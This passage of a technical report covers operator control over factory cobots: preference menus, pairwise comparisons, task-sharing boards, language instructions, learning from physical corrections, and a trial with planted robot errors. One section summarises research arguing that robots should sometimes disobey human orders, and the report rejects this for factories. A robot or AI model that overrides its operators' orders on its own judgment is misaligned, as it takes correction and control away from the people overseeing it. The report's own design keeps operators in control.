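4. It tests the settings that the new weights lead to and shows the updated menu.

For example, if the favourite had weights of 0.5 on time, 0.25 on posture and 0.25 on fairness, and the random factors were 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the products would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.25. These rescale to about 0.57, 0.19 and 0.24, so the next menu stays close to what the person liked. The program scores a setting mainly by its worst weighted goal, so it can find compromises that a weighted sum would miss.

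Heidari and colleagues evaluated the method with a simulated decision-maker whose favourite they knew in advance. A real operator may change their mind between rounds, and each round at a workstation requires running unfamiliar settings on a real arm. It would make sense for the integrator and a few operators to go through the rounds together before production starts and leave three or four settings on the menu.

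### AmPL-RULA, a method based on comparisons

An operator who cannot say at what angle a part should arrive may still be able to tell which of two angles was easier to work with. In *A framework for human–robot collaboration enhanced by preference learning and ergonomics*, Meregalli Falerni, Pomponi and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons to build AmPL-RULA, a method that combines active multi-preference learning with the RULA posture score. It searches for the best position and tilt of the gripper while the robot holds one half of an assembly and the person fits the other.

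In each round, the person tries a new pose and compares it with their favourite so far. There are five possible answers, from "much better" to "much worse", with "as good as" in the middle. The person also says how certain they are, on four levels from "not so sure" to "absolutely sure". The algorithm then gives every candidate pose a score,

a = F − δZ + P + ηK,

and the pose with the lowest score comes next. The terms are as follows:

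- **F, the surrogate function.** This is an estimate of how much the person would dislike the pose. It stands in for the person's real preferences, which nobody can write down as a formula. The algorithm fits it to the answers so far and uses it to predict the answers for poses the person has not tried. It runs from about 0 for the best pose to 1 for the worst.
- **Z, exploration.** This is zero for poses the person has already tried and grows with the distance from them. Subtracting it makes unfamiliar poses more attractive, which keeps the search from settling on the first tolerable pose.
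- **δ, the weight on exploration.** It starts at 1. When the person prefers the new pose, it drops to 0.2 and the search stays nearby. Each time the person prefers the old favourite, it rises by 0.4, up to a maximum of 2, and the search moves further away.
- **P, the penalty term.** Users can mark poses they want to avoid, and P raises the score of poses near them.
- **K, the ergonomic penalty.** This is zero if the predicted RULA score is below 5, and (RULA − 5) / 2 otherwise. Its weight η is 1.

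The penalty is zero up to a RULA score of 5, 0.5 at 6 and 1 at 7, so the person's preference alone decides between poses that score 5 or lower. Meregalli Falerni and colleagues chose this threshold to leave people some freedom, since the most comfortable posture does not always have the best score. But RULA already calls for changes soon at a score of 5. A factory that wants to discourage poses with that score could start the penalty at 4, which would give them a penalty of 0.5.

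An illustrative calculation shows how the terms work together. No zones are marked, so P is zero.

| Candidate pose | F | Z | Predicted RULA | Score with δ = 0.2 | Score with δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the favourite | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | **0.06** | −0.30 |
| Far away, good posture | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.22 | **−1.40** |
| Far away, poor posture | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.72 | −0.90 |

Just after the person finds a better pose, δ is 0.2 and the algorithm selects another one close by. After the person rejects several poses in a row, δ is 2 and the algorithm searches further away. At that point even the poor posture scores better than the pose close to the favourite, so the algorithm could select a posture with a RULA score of 6 for the person to try. Holding it for a few seconds should do no harm, but an operator with an injured shoulder needs a way to skip a pose.

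The method predicts the RULA score from the robot's pose and the person's height using Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that interpolates between measured examples. Once the model is trained, the workstation no longer needs a camera to track the operator's body, which suits a factory where people dislike being filmed.

### What 20 people's comparisons achieved

Meregalli Falerni and colleagues tested the method with 20 volunteers aged 24 to 40, of whom 11 were left-handed. A Fanuc cobot held one half of a small 3D-printed gearbox and the participant fitted the other. The gripper's position varied in steps of 10 cm and its tilt in steps of 10°, which gave 9 × 4 × 7 positions and 10 × 10 tilts, or 25,200 possible poses. Each participant made at most 30 comparisons. Afterwards, participants moved the robot by hand to the pose they liked best, and the researchers measured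 how far the algorithm's result was from it.

The mean difference was 0.12 m in position and 12.19° in tilt. That is a good result for a search through so many poses, and the algorithm identified the person's preferred hand in most cases. The errors may still be too large for some jobs. The error in height alone averaged 9 cm, almost half the 20 cm range that the earlier decision-rights table allows at the lifting station. One of the two tilt angles was off by 11.65° on average, more than a full step.

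All 20 participants ended up with a posture in the low-risk range, though some had a RULA score of 4 and could have scored lower. It is unclear how much the ergonomic penalty contributed, because the poses that participants chose by hand were also low-risk. People may have avoided awkward postures on their own.

The RULA predictions were less accurate. In four datasets of 33 robot poses each, the prediction was wrong by 0.9 points on average, and for 15.1% of the poses (about 20 of 132) it put the posture on the wrong side of the threshold of 5. A prediction that is too low leaves a bad posture unpenalized, and one that is too high steers people away from a good posture. During the test, a depth camera measured the actual score after each try, and this measurement was used to correct the model. A factory that removes the camera after training, as the method allows, loses this correction.

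Participants had trouble with the questions. Some found it unnatural to answer "much better" and then say they were unsure, so they tended to give strong answers with the highest certainty. Others said there were too many choices. The researchers propose allowing only high certainty with the strongest answers, but asking just "Which was better?" might work almost as well. Most participants also found it hard to tell the poses apart towards the end, which suggests the method should stop when answers become uncertain instead of running to a fixed limit of 30.

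The experiment had no comparison group. Nobody worked with a fixed pose set to elbow height or with a version of the method that left out the ergonomic penalty, so the results don't show how much the algorithm's suggestions or the penalty helped. The hand-guided pose is an imperfect benchmark because participants chose it after trying many of the algorithm's suggestions and may have imitated one they remembered. The gearbox weighed only 250 g, and the test was shorter than a working shift.

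If people can move the robot to the right handover position by hand, they probably shouldn't have to make 30 comparisons first. Comparisons are more useful for things an operator can feel but can't easily demonstrate, such as how quickly the arm approaches or when it starts to slow down.

### Marking zones and guiding the arm by hand

The penalty term in AmPL-RULA is a simple way of marking zones to avoid. For a marked height, the penalty on a new pose is

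P = w × ζ / (d² + ζ),

where w is the strength the user chooses, d is the difference between the two heights, and ζ controls how far the penalty spreads. With w = 1 and ζ = 0.01 m² (illustrative values), the penalty is 1 at the marked height, 0.5 at a distance of 10 cm and 0.2 at 20 cm. The method adds up a separate penalty for each coordinate. An operator who marks a height therefore discourages it everywhere, even if it was only a nuisance on the left side of the bench.

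The penalty makes the robot less likely to enter a zone but does not prevent it from doing so. The robot will still go there if every other pose is worse, and an operator who believes the zone is blocked could put a hand in it. The screen should label such a zone "avoid if possible". Keeping the arm out altogether requires a new safety limit, and the integrator must first check that the detour is no more dangerous.

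Hand guiding is the most direct way to set a position. The operator moves the arm to where the part should be and presses a button to store the position. The operator doesn't need to know anything about weights and can see the result before it takes effect. The station should have the operator choose whether the new position applies only to this part (an action override) or to all later ones (an objective override). The stored position doesn't include the operator's reason for choosing it, so if the next part is twice as long, the height may be wrong.

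### Asking operators or waiting for them to speak

Several of these controls depend on feedback from the operator, so the designer has to decide whether the robot asks for it or the operator offers it. A robot that asks at set times collects more answers than one that waits, but it may ask when the operator has nothing to report. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in virtual reality in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method in which people judge a system's behaviour and the system learns to do more of what they approve of.

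The 44 participants sorted objects in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot brought them crates and took them away. They could press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt.

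| | Asked at set times | Free to speak up |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Multiplying these averages gives roughly 0.6 complaints per person in the group that the system prompted and 1.2 in the other. The unprompted group therefore gave fewer judgements but about twice as many complaints.

When people could choose when to give feedback, their judgements also matched their feelings of safety better. Each one-unit rise in their standardised score for perceived safety made the odds of a thumbs-up almost three times higher, while in the prompted group the odds hardly changed. The interval for the difference between the groups was wide (0.13 to 1.9 on the model's scale) but excluded zero. Volunteered feedback may also have been more sensitive to how close the robot came to colliding with the participant, but the interval for that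 difference included zero. Mental workload and the time spent on each answer did not differ credibly between the groups, so the extra questions seem to have added little burden.

Coroiu and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the prompted version. The question appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a good mood. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so a participant could reasonably answer that the distance was "sufficient" even if it felt too close. Better timing and wording might narrow the gap between the groups.

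Other features of the study make it harder to apply to a factory. The participants worked at the researchers' own institute, the robots were humanoids moving around a room, and each session lasted at most 15 minutes. The robot did not learn from the feedback, so the experiment measured how informative the answers were, not whether they would have improved the robot. The study left out four people who gave no feedback, but a factory that relies on voluntary feedback will also have operators who give none, some because they are afraid to complain.

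A sensible design would always keep a feedback button available and occasionally ask the operator a question at a neutral moment, such as the start of a break. The planner should not treat a lack of response as approval.

In the same publication, Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from human feedback and the researchers measured effects on both the robot and the people. Only three concerned industry. Most were pilot experiments with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit the robots' intended users. Researchers often measured how much feedback people gave and how satisfied they were, but trust and perceived safety were measured in only one study each. The robots usually needed training in simulation first, because human feedback alone was not enough to teach them a task. Researchers therefore know more about how to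 collect feedback than about whether it makes workers safer.

### Letting workers divide the tasks

Dividing the work between person and robot requires no weights. Schmidbauer's *Adaptive Task Sharing Between Humans and Cobots in Assembly Processes* presents a method that leaves as much of this choice as possible to the worker. An engineer first lists the tasks and checks whether the robot can reach, lift and grip the parts, and whether any other technical or safety problem rules out using the robot. Tasks the robot can't do go to the worker, and tasks with a poor posture score go to the robot. The rest are "shareable".

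Before work begins, the worker sees three lanes on a screen, for human, robot and shareable tasks, and drags each shareable task into the human or robot lane. A dashboard shows how the allocation affects time, cost and physical strain. A new task stays with the worker until they have learned to do it at a set speed, so that they acquire the skill before the robot can take over the task. After that, the screen displays a question every 15 minutes or every ten rounds, whichever comes first, about whether the worker is happy with the variety of tasks.

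Schmidbauer tried this with a timing relay, an electronic component that takes 18 tasks to test, assemble and label. Four tasks had to stay with the worker. The robot had to fetch the casings because reaching for them gave the worker a RULA score of 6, though moving the casings closer would also have solved the problem. Either the worker or the robot could do the remaining 13 tasks, which makes 2¹³ = 8,192 possible divisions.

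These choices greatly affect output and cost. A relay took about 43 seconds if the worker did nearly everything and 166 seconds if the robot did all it could, because the arm had to move slowly near people. In an illustrative eight-hour shift without breaks, the workstation would produce about 675 relays in the first case and 173 in the second. The cost per relay ranged from €0.62 to €2.94. A factory that gives workers this choice needs to agree on a minimum output with them, or the supervisor will soon take the choice away.

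Twenty-five experienced workers tried the station at the Austrian company that makes the relay. Each worked once with a division of tasks they had chosen and once doing only the tasks the robot couldn't do. Eighteen preferred to choose. When they chose, the workers felt more competent and more in control, and were more satisfied with the division of tasks, but not with the way the work went or with its result. They rated the collaboration with the robot as better when they had no choice. They gave the robot 78% of the manual tasks and 63% of the cognitive ones, such as comparing a circuit board with the order list. Four of the 25 gave it every shareable task.

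The result is encouraging, but the fixed division left workers with only four tasks, so some may have preferred the greater variety rather than the choice itself. A fairer test would compare the workers' own divisions with a varied one chosen by an engineer. The station also had no safety certification. The division of tasks affects when the worker and the arm reach into the same space, so an integrator would have to validate every combination of tasks that workers can select, or limit the combinations.

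Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023) note in *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* that earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. In one of them, participants were more satisfied when the robot assigned the tasks than when they had to assign them themselves. Those participants came from a university, and students in a one-off experiment have less reason to care who does which task than people who do the job every day.

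Engineers are also poor at guessing which tasks workers want to hand over. In *Assessing MSDs before Introduction of a Cobot* (2023), researchers asked five operators which tasks they would give to a future cobot. Two chose the physical handling. Two others chose the visual inspection, and one of them explained that making decisions and taking responsibility was the hardest part of the job. The fifth wanted to keep handling the jugs, with some help, because that was how he noticed defects. Five people are too few to show what is typical, but dividing the tasks by physical strain alone would have disappointed some of them.

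The robot can also make the first proposal. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which workers negotiate tasks through an augmented-reality display. Each time a worker rejects a task, the planner raises the penalty for assigning it to that person again. This saves the worker from arranging 13 tasks by hand. In a team, however, the tasks one person keeps rejecting may go to a colleague who never rejects any, so the planner should consider each person's workload as well as their rejections.

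### Instructions in ordinary language

Language can express goals that no other control on the station covers, such as "keep the heavy ones for after lunch". The review by Lagomarsino and colleagues describes three ways of using a large language model or a similar model for this:

- The model plans the robot's actions itself, step by step.
- It translates the instruction into a formal goal, and a conventional planner works out how to reach it.
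- It modifies an existing plan, for example by adding a constraint or an intermediate stop.

The second and third kinds of system are better suited to a factory, because an engineer can inspect the formal goal or the change to the plan. In one system of the second kind, when the user says "I have a headache", the model adds suitable goals to the plan and raises the penalty for giving that person any task that would make the headache worse. In another system, the model writes the formula that scores the robot's behaviour. This gives the operator the most influence, but few operators could check whether the formula matches what they meant.

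Even simple instructions can be ambiguous. If someone says "be careful with that", the robot has to work out what "that" is and how to be careful with it. At the lifting station, being careful could mean a slower approach, more distance or a gentler grip, though a gentler grip might drop the part. A human coworker would probably ask what the speaker meant. Lagomarsino and colleagues warn that these models often give overconfident answers to ambiguous instructions instead of asking for clarification, and they regard this as an open research problem.

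The station can reduce the risk by limiting the model to filling in a form whose fields are the goals and ranges in the decision-rights table. The operator confirms the result before it takes effect. If an operator says "my shoulder hurts today", the screen might show this message (with illustrative numbers): "Parts will arrive at 98 cm instead of 112 cm until the end of your shift. Each part will take 3 seconds longer. Change this?" If the instruction doesn't fit any field, the screen should show that and include an option to send it to the supervisor. The confirmation catches misunderstandings only if the operator reads it, which is another reason to show a height in centimetres rather than a weight of 1.8.

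Speech has practical problems too. Fant-Male and Pieters point out that speech recognition may fail on an operator's accent or dialect, and that some people may not speak the system's language well enough. The Slovenian company already has a language barrier among its operators. Typed instructions in the operator's own language, with a confirmation in the same language, might help there. But operators who explain why they want a change may reveal something about their health, so the station should store the new setting and delete what they said or typed.

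### Choosing the right control

The choice of method depends first on urgency. If the arm is about to hit someone or the operator's posture already hurts, the operator must be able to stop or slow the arm without opening a menu or talking to a language model. Changing the goal can wait until the arm has stopped.

If there is time, the kind of goal determines the control:

| What the operator wants to change | Control to offer |
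|---|---|
| Where the part arrives | Hand guiding |
| How a movement feels, such as the speed of approach | A few pairwise comparisons |
| The balance between time, posture and fairness | A short menu, with sliders for experienced operators |
| Which areas the arm should stay away from | Marked zones, with a preview of the new path |
| Who does which task | A task board that shows time and strain |
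| Anything else | Words, which the system translates into one of the settings above |

How much checking the change needs then depends on how easily it can be undone. If it affects only the operator, and the operator can undo it before the next part arrives, it can take effect immediately. If it affects colleagues or adds up over days, the station should show the consequences, request the agreement that the decision-rights table requires, and set an end date. If a single mistake could cause irreversible damage, the integrator should control the setting.

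In one morning, an operator with a sore shoulder might stop the arm when a part arrives too high, guide it down to a better height and store that height for themselves, all without asking anyone. To hand some of the heavy lifts to a colleague for the rest of the week, they use the task board, and the colleague has to agree.

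## Teaching the robot from operators' corrections

When an operator at the lifting station pulls a part 10 cm lower, the designer has to decide how the robot should respond. It can treat the pull as a disturbance. Under impedance control, a common way to control an arm that people may touch, the arm behaves as if a spring held it to its planned path, so it gives way and then returns. This suits an accidental bump, but an operator who wants the part lower has to pull every time. The robot can also adjust the rest of the current movement to fit the pull, then return to the old plan for the next part. Or it can infer from the pull that its objective was wrong and change the weights it plans with.

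*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared a robot that obeyed each correction once with one that also learned from it, in a simulation where the robot carried coffee and a person wanted it to avoid a laptop. The learning robot needed fewer corrections, and after four it avoided the laptop by itself. What a robot learns can also carry over to new situations, so one that people have corrected to pass closer to one table will pass closer to the next. At the lifting station, a learned weight on handover height would still apply to a part with a new shape, but a position stored by hand guiding may not. If the station handles only one part, storing the position is simpler and more accurate.

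### From a push to a new weight

Much of this research builds on a method that Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) set out in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. The robot plans with a weighted cost, as in the earlier handover example, over features such as the path's length or its distance from the table. The person has their own weights in mind, which the robot doesn't know. The method assumes that people push the arm towards paths they prefer, though not perfectly, and with no more effort than necessary. It then works as follows:

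1. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost under its current weights.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed. The result is its estimate of the path the person wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights:

   new weights = old weights − step size × (features of corrected path − features of planned path).

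4. It plans the movement again with the new weights.

If a correction reduces a feature, the person presumably dislikes that feature, so its weight goes up. (Bajcsy and colleagues write the rule for rewards instead of costs, which turns the minus sign before the step size into a plus.)

As an illustrative example, suppose the robot gives a weight of 1 to path length and 1 to hand-height error, the distance between the part and the height of the operator's elbow. The operator pulls the arm down, which adds 0.1 to the path length and removes 0.2 from the height error. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

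(1, 1) − 1 × (0.1, −0.2) = (0.9, 1.2).

Height now counts for more and path length for less. With a step size of 0.5, the weights would be (0.95, 1.1), so the robot would learn more slowly, but a mistaken pull would change the weights less.

In this example, the corrected path already scored 0.1 better than the planned one under the old weights. The planner had missed a better path, which sometimes happens when a planner searches only near its starting path. The weights may have been fine, but the rule changes them anyway because it treats every correction as a sign that the weights are wrong. An integrator can have the software compare the two scores before changing the weights and report a planning fault if the corrected path already scored better.

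### What the experiments found

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. In each of three tasks, the arm started with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. Participants had to correct it by hand. They worked with a robot that learned from their pushes and with one that treated pushes as disturbances. In all three tasks, they used significantly less force and time with the learning robot.

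| Rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Pushes as disturbances | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The comparison was easy for the learning robot to win because the other robot could not learn at all. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the correct path beforehand, so nobody was teaching their own preference. The last row, which matters most for a factory, shows that learning did not make the robot easier to anticipate. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

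The laboratory arm was built to yield when pushed, but many factory cobots stop when someone touches them. At the lifting station, operators would therefore have to correct the arm in a hand-guiding mode, probably while it holds the part still for inspection.

Recent work tries to learn more from each correction. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a correction helped a robot infer early where the person wanted the arm to go, but helped little with learning the exact limits of the task. An intervention does not prove that the robot was doing something wrong. In an earlier study that they cite as their own, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot looked more competent.

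In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm picking up and placing objects. They turned each correction into many small comparisons. They treated the corrected movement as better than the one it replaced, and each moment before the intervention as better than the next, assuming that the person grew steadily less satisfied. Using both kinds of comparison, their model did well at inferring the person's goal and predicting when the person would step in, and it did about as well for people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

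In tuning runs, the best forecasts were off by 0.94 seconds on average. That is too imprecise for collision protection, but the robot could use such a forecast to ask a question before the operator loses patience. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives people's corrections a narrower role. They set the direction and scale of the adjustments the arm may make to its movements. The robot then finds the best adjustment by trial and error against a task reward. This could work well for a task with a clear measure of success, such as inserting a plug. But if the reward at a workstation were cycle time alone and an operator pulled the arm to make the work more comfortable, the robot would use that correction only to search for faster movements.

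### Pushes that teach the wrong thing

A pull often changes more than the operator intended. In the worked example, the operator wanted the part lower and had no opinion about path length, yet the weight on path length fell. Losey and colleagues propose scaling the features to make them comparable, then updating only the one that changed most. In the example, the weights would then become (1, 1.2). In their simulation of an imprecise person, this "one-at-a-time" rule cut the number of time steps needing correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

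Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When two weights were wrong at the start, the one-at-a-time rule ended closer to the right objective. When only one was wrong, it protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but learned the height above the table less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo, though their corrections took no less time or force. The one-at-a-time rule seems a sensible default for a workstation with several objectives.

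A missing feature is harder to deal with. Suppose an operator pushes the part sideways to get better light on it, and the robot has no feature for light. The push also happens to lower the part a little, so the robot concludes that the operator cares about height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect such cases by asking how efficient the push was. Someone who only wanted the part lower would have pushed straight down. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and its confidence is

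β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − gentlest push²)),

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on human effort. If the actual push has a strength of 10 and the gentlest equivalent 9 (illustrative units), the difference in brackets is 19. If the gentlest equivalent is only 3, the difference is 91 and the confidence is almost five times lower. The robot then scales down its update according to how likely it is that its features explain the push. If it multiplies the update by 0.1, the weights in the worked example move only to (0.99, 1.02).

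In one example, a person kept straightening a cup, but the robot had no feature for the cup's angle. With fixed confidence, the robot wrongly changed its weight on height, and its path began to oscillate. With estimated confidence, it left the weight unchanged. The method still fails when a known feature happens to explain the push well. For example, if an operator pulls the part straight down, the robot can't tell whether they want to see its top edge or have a sore shoulder.

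The robot can settle some of these cases by asking the operator. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks the person to explain objectives that their demonstrations left unclear. At the lifting station, a question such as "Lower for your arms, or to see the part?" would take a few seconds, but the answer helps only if the robot has a feature that corresponds to it.

### Startled operators, shared robots and drift

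Under the basic rule, the further a push moves the path, the more the robot learns from it. A startled operator who shoves the arm away therefore teaches it more than one who nudges it thoughtfully. The simplest protection is for the robot to learn nothing from a push just before or after a protective stop, and to cap the change from any single push. A tired operator's pushes are harder to interpret, because the operator may push clumsily but may also need the part lower. A change learned late in a shift should expire when the shift ends.

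*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when people overcorrect. For a single weight, an update brings the robot closer to the person's true weight if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the remaining error. This is the paper's condition for stable learning. If the weight is 1.0 and the operator's true weight is 1.2 (again illustrative), an update of 0.3 overshoots to 1.3 but still halves the error. An update of 0.5 takes the weight to 1.5, further from 1.2 than it started, and the operator now has to push back. The weight can then swing between too high and too low without settling.

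Mehta and colleagues address this by training an adjustment to the learning rule in advance, using simulated people who push imprecisely. In a test with 12 participants, the adjusted rule learned more accurately than both the one-at-a-time rule and a version of Bobu and colleagues' approach, and participants spent less time correcting the robot. But the training requires guessing which preferences are likely. Mehta and colleagues warn that if the adjustment is too strong, it can pull the robot towards the expected preferences and prevent people from teaching it others. In a factory, this would be worst for an operator whose needs the designer did not foresee, such as someone who works seated.

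These experiments also provide little evidence about robots with several teachers. Mehta and colleagues assume one person and one interaction, and Losey and colleagues note that objectives differ between people and even from day to day. If everyone's corrections change the same weights, the person who corrects most often has the most influence. For example, if each correction changes the posture weight by 0.02, and Ana raises it ten times a day while Bojan lowers it twice, the weight rises by 0.16 a day and by 0.8 in a working week. Bojan may make fewer corrections simply because he is more patient, or more reluctant to be seen correcting the robot. The station should therefore learn personal settings separately for each operator and leave shared settings to the agreement between them.

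Drift can happen even with a single operator. The basic update rule permanently adds every correction to a running total. Errors in the weight the operator means to change are partly self-correcting, because people stop pulling once the part arrives at the right height. Nothing similar limits the side effects on other weights. If every correction had the same side effect as in the worked example, ten of them would bring the weight on path length from 1 to 0. The eleventh would make it negative, and the planner would start to favor longer paths.

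Random nudges add up too. Suppose an operator nudges one part in ten, or 65 a day, and each nudge moves a weight up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. After 20 working days the typical distance from the starting point is

0.01 × √(65 × 20) ≈ 0.36,

although nobody wanted any change. If the weight on posture drifts past the 1.5 at which the handover in the earlier example switches from high to low, every part suddenly takes three seconds longer. A limit on the total change, or a slow pull back towards the tested weights, would contain this. How well such measures work over weeks is unknown. Mehta and colleagues reset their robot after every trial, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should carry what it has learned into its next task.

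### Should the robot ever disobey?

A robot that learns what operators want may at some point receive an order that contradicts what it has learned. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that obeying every order has a price. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The person and the robot have the same goal, which is to get the person what they want.
2. The person knows what that is and the robot does not.
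3. The person's orders are evidence about it, because better orders are more likely than worse ones.
4. The person sometimes gives a poor order.
5. A robot that always obeys repeats those mistakes, so it can never do better than the person's orders.
6. A robot that combines all the orders so far can estimate what the person wants and choose the best action for that estimate. If its model of the person is right, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and better if the person makes mistakes.

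A hypothetical example shows why the sixth step works. Suppose low handovers are always better for an operator, who asks for them 80% of the time. A robot that obeys each order is right 80% of the time, while one that follows the majority of the operator's last 11 orders is right almost 99% of the time.

Milli and colleagues also show that the advantage depends on the robot's model. Suppose 70% of the parts are better delivered low and 30% are better delivered high because they need more light, and the robot can't tell them apart. The operator still gives the correct order 80% of the time for each kind of part. Most orders are for "low", so the robot learns to deliver every part low. It is then right only 70% of the time, while an obedient robot would be right 80% of the time. It also treats the operator's correct orders for "high" as mistakes.

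In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models of human preferences lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features still did better than obedient ones, and erred towards obedience. Designers who are unsure whether operators care about something should therefore include it in the robot's model.

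The form of the model can cause the same problem. A robot that assumes people choose by giving each goal a weight will never follow an order that no set of weights can explain. Setting B, the earlier compromise with a cycle time of 46 seconds, is such a case, so the robot would treat an operator's request for it as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the same action. It should nearly always find that it would. If it often doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude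 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Rules for a factory robot

The argument's first two premises are doubtful in a factory. The robot also serves the employer's output target, so its goal is not simply the operator's. Operators know their own comfort but may not know how a change affects a colleague on the next shift. Disobedience could help most when people give erratic orders, but these people may include new or tired operators, whom a robot should be especially slow to overrule.

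A factory can still use what the robot infers, provided that the robot uses it to make suggestions and not to disobey operators. The table shows how this might work at the lifting station, with illustrative numbers.

| What happens | What the robot does now | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses stop | Stops in the approved exit state | Nothing |
| Someone bumps the arm and triggers a protective stop | Stops, or backs off if someone is trapped | Nothing |
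| The operator pulls a part lower | Leaves that part where the operator put it | Counts one pull downwards |
| The operator pulls six parts in a row lower | The same | Proposes a lower height on the screen |
| The operator accepts the proposal | Uses the new height from the next part on | Stores it for that operator, within the permitted range |

A robot should obey every stop. Suppose it could tell needless stops from necessary ones with 99.9% accuracy, and each needless stop took five seconds. If 999 of 1,000 stops were needless, ignoring them would save about 83 minutes, but the robot might also ignore the one that someone needed. No factory should accept that trade. Milli and colleagues' argument concerns average results, which can look good even if a worker's hand is crushed.

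**The robot learns only within fixed limits.** Learned weights stay within the ranges in the decision-rights table, and under the one-way rule, no number of pushes can loosen a safety limit. The fixed limits also contain the damage when the robot learns something wrong, including from overly cautious corrections.

**The robot should ask the operator before making a lasting change.** It might say, "You have lowered the last six parts by about 8 cm. Should I deliver them at 102 cm from now on?" Lagomarsino and colleagues argue that people can stay in control only if robots make their internal state and next actions clear, and the study by Bajcsy and colleagues suggests that learning alone won't achieve this. Waiting for six pulls in the same direction filters out many accidents, but 65 random nudges a day would still produce such a run about once a day, and the operator would have to decline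 the proposal. The robot should then discard those six pulls, or it will soon ask again.

Confirmation slows learning, and an operator in a hurry may accept a proposal without reading it. But they would notice a wrong height at the next lift and could undo the change. If a proposal affects colleagues, the robot should keep the old setting until it has the agreement that the decision-rights table requires.

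## Testing whether operator oversight works

A factory that gives operators some control over a cobot's goals should check whether that control helps. At the lifting station, oversight works if fewer people get hurt, the work strains them less, the load is shared more fairly, the line still produces enough, and operators catch the robot's wrong choices. Counting how often operators use the control is not enough, because someone can adjust a slider every day and still get a sore shoulder.

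| Aim | What to measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer harms | Injuries, near misses and protective stops | Injuries are too rare to count in a short trial |
| Lower strain | Minutes per shift at a RULA score of 5 or more, and soreness at the end of the shift | Operators may report less soreness because they like the new control |
| Fairer loads | The worst-off worker's load relative to capacity, over a week | A fair rota can look unfair on any single day |
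| Acceptable output | Parts per shift that pass a second inspection | A count of all parts rewards rushed inspection |
| Wrong choices caught | The share of the robot's errors that operators correct, and the share of its good choices that they override | An operator who overrides everything catches every error |

The factory should set a minimum for each aim before testing, because the aims can conflict. In the earlier example, raising the posture weight cut output from 650 parts a day to 609. The operator might call that change a success and the supervisor a failure.

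### A trial with planted errors

The trial would compare three versions of the same workstation:

- **No override.** Operators can stop the arm for safety, because nobody may run the station without a stop button, but they cannot change anything else.
- **Action override.** They can also slow the arm or move the part it is holding.
- **Objective override.** They can also store a new handover height or change the weight on posture.

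The version with fixed settings should use the best ones the integrator can find, such as a handover at each operator's elbow height. Otherwise the measured benefit of the objective override will include the gain from correcting a poor default.

Each operator should work with all three versions, since people differ a great deal in build and speed. The order must vary between operators, because people improve with practice. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), teams took 585 seconds on average to assemble a Lego model in their first trial and 519 in their third. If a factory always tested the objective override last, some of the improvement from practice would look like a benefit of the override. Three versions can be ordered in six ways, so with 12 operators, two would work in each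 order.

During the trial, the robot makes some deliberate mistakes, none of which may breach a safety limit. It might deliver one part 15 cm too high, start to put a rejected part on the pallet, or give one of two operators most of the heavy parts. It might also switch to a wrong posture weight, so that every later part arrives too high.

The last kind of error is the most useful for comparing the overrides. Suppose the weight goes wrong after the first 100 of 650 parts (the numbers for this trial are illustrative). An operator with only action overrides must lower each of the other 550 parts or accept it as it arrives. An operator with an objective override who reacts after five parts prevents the error in the remaining 545. If the testers count only corrections, the first operator might score 550 and the second 1, so they should count the parts that arrived badly as well as the errors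 that operators noticed.

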